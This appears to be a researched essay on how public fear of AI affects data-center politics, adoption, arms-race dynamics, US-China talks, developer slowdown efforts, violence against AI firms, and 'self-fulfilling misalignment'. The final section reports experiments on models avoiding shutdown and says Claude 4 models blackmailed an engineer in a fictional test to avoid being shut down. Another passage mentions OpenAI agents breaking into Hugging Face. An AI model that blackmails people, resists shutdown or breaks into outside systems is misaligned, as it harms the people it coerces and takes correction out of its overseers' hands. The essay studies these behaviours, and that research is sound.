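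Some opponents worry that AI may not be worth much, rather than that it will cause the harms described in headlines. Interconnected quotes Sarah Babbs, an activist in Saline, Michigan, who thinks AI companies have a failing business and a product that "isn't even that good". She is afraid her town will end up with an abandoned building, so convincing her that AI is harmless wouldn't change her mind.

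Fear of AI probably explains only a minority of the cancellations and moratoria, but it may add to opposition that has other causes. A resident who is already angry about her electricity bill has even less reason to accept a data center if she also thinks AI will take her son's job. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both concerns and then tracking how their towns voted.

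### Whether fear keeps people from using AI

AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology despite public fear. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and ChatGPT alone had about 800 million a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many more people would have used AI if they had been less worried, or whether people avoid it for certain tasks.

#### At work

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations that ChatGPT could affect, including journalists, teachers and software developers. Around the end of 2023, about half had used it. Those who hadn't often said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training, and few said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on it. Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers, chosen at random, how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This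 changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on their use of it. Opinions about AI may therefore influence use less than practical obstacles do.

At the office, fear of being judged for using AI may matter more than fear of the technology. Oguz Acar and his colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower than the others did. Workers who expect this reaction have a reason to avoid AI, or to use it secretly, even if they aren't afraid of the technology.

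#### In medicine

Chiara Longoni and her colleagues offered business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of those offered a diagnosis by a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer. The students had heard that both were about equally accurate, so distrust reduced uptake by about a third. In further experiments, people distrusted the machine mainly because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them. A hospital could reduce this doubt about quality by having a doctor make the final decision. The study came out in 2019, when few people had talked to a capable AI system, so the gap may be smaller today.

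#### In education

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Their research included students deciding whether to use AI for their assignments. People who knew less also tended to find AI scarier and less ethical, but it seemed like magic to them, and this outweighed the worry.

Distrust of AI can protect students' learning, even if they or their parents distrust it for other reasons. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

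### Estimating a forgone benefit

To estimate what fear costs in a case like this, multiply three numbers:

forgone benefit = people who could use the system × share who don't because of fear × average net benefit to each

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening gives unusually good evidence for the last number. Two radiologists normally examine every mammogram in Sweden. Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI rated each scan and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

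If a region that screens 100,000 women a year delayed using AI for a year purely because people feared it, it would miss 140 cancers that AI would have helped to find, assuming 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women. This is a large loss for a single region, and scaling it up to all of Europe could produce an alarming total.

But finding a cancer early helps only if it would otherwise have done harm, and some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. The trial therefore also counted the cancers that doctors found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By this measure, a year's delay would lead to 21 more such cancers instead of 140 missed ones, though neither figure is a number of deaths.

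The share who don't use a system because of fear is even harder to estimate, and screening trials can't measure it. Hospitals also wait because of cost, old computer systems, or a reasonable wish to see the results of the trial. If fear explained a tenth of the delay, the estimate would fall to 14 missed cancers, or about 2 additional cancers between screenings. The same evidence can therefore support figures that differ by a factor of about seventy. Estimates of the lives lost by delaying superintelligence are even less reliable, because no such system exists to test.

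### When less investment is a gain

People who think AI companies are moving recklessly would be pleased if fear slowed investment. Advanced models need a lot of computing power, so building fewer data centers might give researchers more time to learn how to control the models before the next ones arrive, though this would help only if people used the time well.

Local bans on data centers are a crude way to slow the AI work that frightens people, because they block a building regardless of what would run inside. They can delay a hospital's software as easily as a dangerous experiment. If computing power became scarce, AI companies might also keep training their next models and give customers less. A shortage could then reduce ordinary use, which has done most of the good so far, before it slowed the work people fear. A limit on the most powerful models would target that work more directly.

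Slower building might also shrink an investment bubble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center costs $10 billion and will be worth $14 billion if demand for AI holds up but only $2 billion if it doesn't. It is worth building only if the chance that demand holds up is greater than two in three. If investors have overestimated that chance, a town that rejects the project may save them from a loss.

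Interconnected argues the opposite, that opponents who fear a bubble could burst it. Big technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits, but they now borrow much more. By August 2026, Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle had issued almost $200 billion of bonds that year, up from just over $100 billion in all of 2025. A data center earns nothing until it opens, but the interest is still due. At 6%, a company that had borrowed $10 billion would pay $600 million in interest for each year of delay. If enough projects ran late, frightened lenders might stop lending even to companies with plenty of customers.

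This could happen, but only if the moratoria delayed far more than three projects. Blocking a data center before a company borrows to build it also leaves less debt to repay than stopping one that is half finished.

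## Effects on cooperation between states and between developers

A country or company that slows its AI work alone may fall behind, so the effects of fear depend partly on whether it helps rivals cooperate. People who fear AI itself have a reason to want everyone to hold back, while those who fear that China or a competing company will get powerful AI first have a reason to hurry.

### The security dilemma

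A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country less safe. The second country responds, which alarms the first, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted conflict.

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how fear affects cooperation between states. Two countries each choose whether to race toward advanced AI or hold back. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

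| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a country's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3.

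If the country comes to fear AI itself, it will see a race as a worse outcome. Suppose its payoff when both countries race falls from 2 to 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 2.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. Fear of the rival makes holding back less attractive. If the country thinks losing the race would mean foreign domination, its payoff for holding back alone might fall from 0 to −3. If the payoff when both race is still 2, the country would then need to be more than 5/6 sure that its rival will hold back.

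| What the country fears | How sure it must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Neither | 67% |
| AI | 33% |
| The rival | 83% |
| Both | 78% |

With these numbers, a country that fears both AI and its rival needs more trust to hold back than a country that fears neither. Fear can also change *p*. Hostile speeches make each side expect the other to race, while evidence that the other side also fears AI makes its restraint more believable.

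Fear of AI can leave a country worse off if its rival doesn't share that fear. Suppose the fear is mistaken, the original payoffs are the true ones, and *p* is 50%. The frightened country holds back and gets 2 on average, when racing would have given it 2.5. If both countries made the same mistake, they would both hold back and get 4 each. But this result depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is best. Someone who expects AI to be safe and enormously useful would give mutual restraint a much lower payoff.

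### The missile gap and Iraq

Steven Pinker blames false alarms about rivals for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by about 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that the United States was behind, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he couldn't show them to the public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

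Public fear helped make the missile gap a good campaign issue, but politicians, newspaper columnists and Air Force officials did much to create that fear. The Kennedy administration also kept building missiles after it learned that the Soviets weren't ahead, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He was describing officials' uncertainty about a rival, which can drive an arms race even when voters are calm.

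The push for war with Iraq came even more clearly from leaders than from the public. Gallup found that support for invading fell from 74% in November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, to 53% in August 2002. A British government memo from July 2002 recorded that officials in Washington already regarded war as inevitable. The Bush administration began its main public campaign about Iraq's weapons that September, after months of falling public support. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear program. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

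Fear left over from September 11 probably made the war easier to sell to the public. But neither case is a good analogy for a frightened public forcing its government into a disastrous response to AI. Both are much more like the fear that China will win the AI race than the fear of AI itself.

### When shared fear helped

Fear has also helped rivals reach agreements. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Public alarm about fallout grew, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and then signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty largely solved the fallout problem but did not end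 the arms race, because both sides continued testing underground.

In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The film was at most a minor cause of the treaty he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to four years later, which scrapped all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had continued deploying such missiles in Europe despite huge protests, and Gorbachev changed Soviet policy after he came to power. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missile sites, so neither had to rely on the other's fear.

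The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Its leaders had good reason to fear plague and smallpox, but they also feared that the Americans were cheating.

An agreement to slow AI would need a way to check compliance, which is harder than it was for atmospheric bomb tests because those scatter fallout that other countries can detect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. That could be difficult when the same model can be used to write business software and to hack an enemy's systems.

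### The story of an AI race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that an AI race, or even talk of one, could be dangerous. Developers in a race have an incentive to cut corners. Talk of a race can help start one, because a government that hears it is losing will want to speed up.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, later argued that the idea of China racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States.

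Those companies have often found the story useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements by officials and companies. One, from a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", was that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

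Companies can profit from the claim that China is racing, but the claim may still be true. The case that China isn't racing also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that models anyone can download were closing the gap with American labs and that policymakers feared handing the lead to China. American officials may still be wrong to treat hard competition from Chinese companies as proof of a plan for world domination, since companies can compete hard without one.

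A race can also start because people act as if one were already under way. *The three main doctrines* quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior staff, according to which "[e]very move, every risk" was meant to keep China from getting ahead. If Chinese officials noticed this, they had good reason to expect the Americans to race, whatever China's own plans had been.

Treating AI as a national security problem can also weaken safety at home. Political scientists call it securitization when leaders present something as a threat to the nation's survival to justify measures that people wouldn't normally accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes weaker limits on acceptable AI risk as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A military that rushes an unreliable system into service because it fears a rival's AI may end up less secure than if it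 had waited. But security officials can also encourage caution. They are used to testing dangerous equipment and protecting it from theft. The Trump administration began restricting some new models in 2026 after seeing what they could do in cyberattacks.

### Talks between governments

The worldwide alarm of 2023 produced some cooperation. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, accepting that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm but not obliging themselves to do anything. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vice President Vance warned in his speech there of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts.

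The United States and China have since made more progress, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That reason for talking doesn't require trust, but it may make Chinese officials careful about what they reveal.

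At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, but it wasn't clear which incidents should be reported through it. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

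A hotline is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before an AI crisis comes.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this and also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Trump thus accepted a way to warn the other side of an accident without accepting limits that might have prevented one.

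When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security, and Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more decisions but is vaguer, because a person who approves a list of targets in seconds is technically "involved".

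In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, and that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip controls would test the two countries' improved relations.

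Chip controls are an example of a security dilemma. They may keep dangerous AI capabilities from China's military, and they could give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely. But Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to win the AI race, which would make an American offer to slow down harder to believe.

### Developers ask for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. It didn't ask anyone to slow down. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, up from 1,224 the day after the letter came out. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

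A small share of the labs' employees signed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn data, that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI operation signed. Many employees may not have seen the letter before it came out. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, and notes that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

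*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the employees turned to Washington because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. The experts say the companies therefore want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder problem than the game between the two countries above. In that game, a player would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race, because 5 is more than 4. Fear that lowered the payoff for both racing from 2 to 0.5 wouldn't change its choice. A penalty of 2 for racing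 would, because it would lower the payoff to 3 for racing alone and to 0 for racing against a racing rival, so holding back would never be the worse choice.

Companies may have more freedom than this suggests. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, without waiting for anyone else. But a short pause after an embarrassing accident sets a company back much less than a year's delay, and customers might even prefer a supplier that stops to fix the problem. Fear of AI should also make winning look less attractive, because a misaligned superintelligence could kill the people who built it along with everyone else. Someone who believes that strongly enough would consider racing alone no better than losing.

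Amodei seems to hold both fears. According to Willison, shortly before the letter came out, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei stressed the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. A person can consistently want a slowdown that includes China and fear one that doesn't, but Chinese officials who read both documents might reasonably wonder whether he wants a mutual slowdown or an American lead.

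### The September calls and the antitrust suit

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter and asked the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down now. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the executives had illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

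American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can separately decide to slow down and can say publicly that they like an idea, but they can't agree with each other to offer customers less. The posts show that three rival executives liked Amodei's proposal, but the subscribers would have to prove that the executives also made an agreement.

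Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Amodei had anticipated the problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption.

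The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds as worried about AI as the defendants. He said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So people who share a fear of AI can still disagree about who should be allowed to act on it. The suit may discourage informal cooperation and push the companies toward the kind of government-backed system that the July letter requested.

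### Did public fear make cooperation easier?

Several of these steps came before the public alarm of September 2026. The two presidents agreed to talks in May, and the employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Officials and researchers were reacting to what AI systems had done rather than to opinion polls. The executives' calls for a slowdown are more likely to have been a response to public alarm, since they came four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, but Amodei also cited rapid progress over the summer.

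Worry about AI has probably made it easier for rivals to talk, but fear of falling behind has helped keep those talks from producing any limits. Public fear could still lead to limits by making a treaty or a law popular, as it did for the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, though there is little sign of this yet.

Strong language about the danger can also make agreement harder. Mowshowitz thinks the July letter won so many signatures partly because it never spelled out the threat of extinction. Nate Soares complained that readers would take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while some signers meant the end of humanity. People with very different fears can sign a vague text, but they may discover how little they agreed on when someone has to decide whether to slow down. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing has the same weakness. The two governments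 could fix much of it by agreeing now on a list of incidents that each must report.

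## Despair, violence and AI models trained on fearful stories

Fear of AI can also do harm that doesn't depend on the decisions of legislators, investors or diplomats. Some frightened people may give up on the future, and a few may turn to violence. AI systems might even learn to misbehave from what people write about dangerous AI.

### Why some people act on a warning and others look away

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation of how people respond to frightening warnings, the extended parallel process model. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think they can do something, they try to reduce the danger.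 Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the person warning them is a manipulator.

Research on frightening messages supports the first half of this model better than the second. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples totaling about 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally had a modest effect in the intended direction, and the effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do what it recommended. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. A 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues covered only experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense of being able to act. In that much smaller set, a stronger threat changed behavior only when people felt able to do something.

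Many of these messages were about health, where people can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by quitting smoking. An ordinary person can't make a superintelligence safe. If Witte is right, warnings of extinction should often lead people to stop listening, which might explain why most voters who said extinction was likely in The Argument's poll didn't list AI among their top issues. A campaign that asks people to phone their senator about a particular bill should then get a better response than one that only warns of extinction.

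### Fatalism

In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker bases his warning about fatalism partly on Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley's 2013 survey of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Just over half put the chance of our way of life ending within a century at 50% or more. According to Pinker, most of this group agreed that the world's future looked so grim that people had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

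He doesn't mention that almost 80% of the whole sample also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. About half of the sample agreed with the gloomy statement, so at least three in ten must have agreed with both. Someone can look after their family and still want to change the world. The survey also can't show whether expecting disaster makes people withdraw or whether withdrawn people tend to expect disaster.

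Émile P. Torres objects mainly to Pinker's conclusions about the people giving the warnings. Pinker says few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of constant talk of doom. Torres lists several who do, including Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the point of studying such risks was not to wallow in gloom, and others who write about "existential hope". Pinker also says people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Torres replies that this is when emotions matter most, because people need motivation to deal with a real danger. These are fair points, but they don't show that warnings leave ordinary readers hopeful.

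### Anxiety and changed plans

Studies of anxiety about AI vary widely in quality. In 2024, Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues published a questionnaire study of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 96% of whom reported a fear of death connected with AI. That is far higher than any figure in the large polls. The sample was small, and questions about existential dread may have prompted people to report feelings they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. The study is poor evidence of how many people suffer from such anxiety in daily life.

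The evidence about career choices is better because it records what young people did rather than what they told a pollster. Daniel Goller and colleagues studied searches on Switzerland's national website for apprenticeships and found a large, lasting drop after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Searches fell most for occupations that involve a lot of thinking and language. But searching for an apprenticeship isn't the same as taking one, and avoiding clerical work could be a sensible response to better AI rather than a harmful fear.

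Evidence on whether fear of extinction from AI changes people's life plans is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 Forbes described a student who left MIT partly because she thought AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for an AI safety organization, so in Witte's terms she was trying to reduce the danger. Nate Soares told The Atlantic that year that he wasn't paying into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. He is still one of the most active campaigners against superintelligence, so his decision not to save doesn't mean he has stopped trying to prevent that outcome.

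Older research suggests that fear of catastrophe could reduce saving more widely. The economist Joel Slemrod compared countries during the Cold War and found that the private saving rate was about 4 percentage points lower where the share of people expecting a world war was 10 points higher. Countries differ in many other ways, so fear may not have caused all of the difference in saving. The loss to an individual could be large. Someone who stops saving $5,000 a year between the ages of 25 and 35 would have about $270,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% return.

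Good evidence about AI and decisions to have children is harder to find. The closest comparison is climate change. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Nobody knows how many of them will have fewer children as a result. People might also feel less helpless about climate change than about AI, since they can fly less or eat less meat.

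### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat it attributed to someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had expelled a member who assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police about him.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking into whether a young woman had helped him.

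Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he was there to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to hurt employees' children. Ellis and colleagues found police records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

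In September, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had also ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centers.

#### Motives

Fear of AI seems to explain only some of these incidents. Federal prosecutors said the document from the Altman case discussed human extinction, which makes fear of AI a plausible motive. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about the suspect's mental health came out at a July hearing, and no court has yet established why he acted. The man who threatened employees' children called it punishment for an alleged theft, which sounds more like a personal grievance than fear.

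Some threats may not be serious. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The chatbot's answers had frustrated him, and he was apparently joking. Anyone using threats against AI companies to measure public fear would have to exclude this one.

People who believe that AI companies are about to kill everyone might see violence as self-defense, so warnings of extinction might encourage it. The main campaigners against superintelligence reject violence. PauseAI, whose public chat server the suspect in the Altman case had used, condemned the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that individual violence wouldn't work, because other people would carry on building AI and only governments could stop all of them. After the attack, Altman wrote that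 anxiety about AI was justified and asked people on all sides to tone down their language.

People who promote AI may also bear some responsibility. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) raises the concern that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. This fits Witte's emphasis on whether people feel able to act, although her model predicts avoidance rather than violence. Someone who thinks a vote or a protest could change what AI companies do has less reason to consider breaking the law. The dozens of local votes on data centers in November may therefore have done some good by giving people an outlet for anger, whatever their effect on construction.

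#### How rare the violence is

About a fifth to a quarter of American adults, or more than 50 million people, expect AI to end humanity. If ten of them attacked or seriously threatened someone because of that belief, that would be about one in five million. The belief alone is therefore almost useless for predicting who will be violent.

Other movements have produced far more violence. The FBI said that animal rights and environmental extremists claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 crimes between 1990 and mid-2004. By the National Abortion Federation's count, opponents of abortion murdered 11 people in the United States between 1977 and 2021. Fear of another technology has also caused more damage. In the spring of 2020, arsonists in Britain attacked dozens of phone masts, many of them apparently because of a false theory that 5G signals spread Covid-19. These totals cover longer periods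 or come from more thorough counts than those for AI, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A single person can also do serious harm. Ted Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down industrial society, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995.

A few attacks can affect many people who weren't involved. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives are reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a company response that could go too far. A company can reasonably look for threats against its staff, but tracking people who only attend protests or write angry posts could discourage the lawful opposition that gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

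### How AI might learn from frightening stories

During pretraining, an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, news stories about strange chatbots and researchers' descriptions of how an AI might deceive its developers. During post-training, developers teach the model to act as a helpful assistant. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on its earlier learning and do what an AI would probably do in a story. If the AIs in its training text usually turn on people, it might do the same.

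Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It would mean that people who warn about dangerous AI are helping to create it. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped draw attention to the idea, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

#### The experiment by Tice and colleagues

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is very small by today's standards. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, and the versions differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One used ordinary web text. For another, an automatic filter removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining documents.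 The other two used ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, drawn from a textbook, tested whether the documents' effect carried over to situations they didn't cover. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

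| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose misaligned actions less often, which supports the theory. But the filter removed neutral writing as well as frightening stories, so the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Adding stories of bad AI made little difference, and none in new situations. Adding stories of good AI had by far the largest effect.

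All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues found a lasting increase in misalignment in some tests where they added the bad-AI stories late in training. They lacked the resources to repeat each training run, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than working as an agent for hours.

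#### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 attempt to repeat the finding with the same invented documents and a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model read 230,000 documents about good AI, another read 230,000 about bad AI, and a third read neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems. On the original type of question, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copies that had read about good and bad AI showed little consistent difference. When the models worked as agents, all three did about equally well on average.

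The copy trained on bad stories even did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI suggests that reading about failures may help a model learn to avoid them faster. This is only a guess, but a simple version of the self-fulfilling theory predicts the opposite.

Anthropic had more success than OpenAI with good examples. In a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefits of training on the principles lasted through later training. The results might differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic emphasized the reasons for good behavior, but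 the two companies also used different models and tests.

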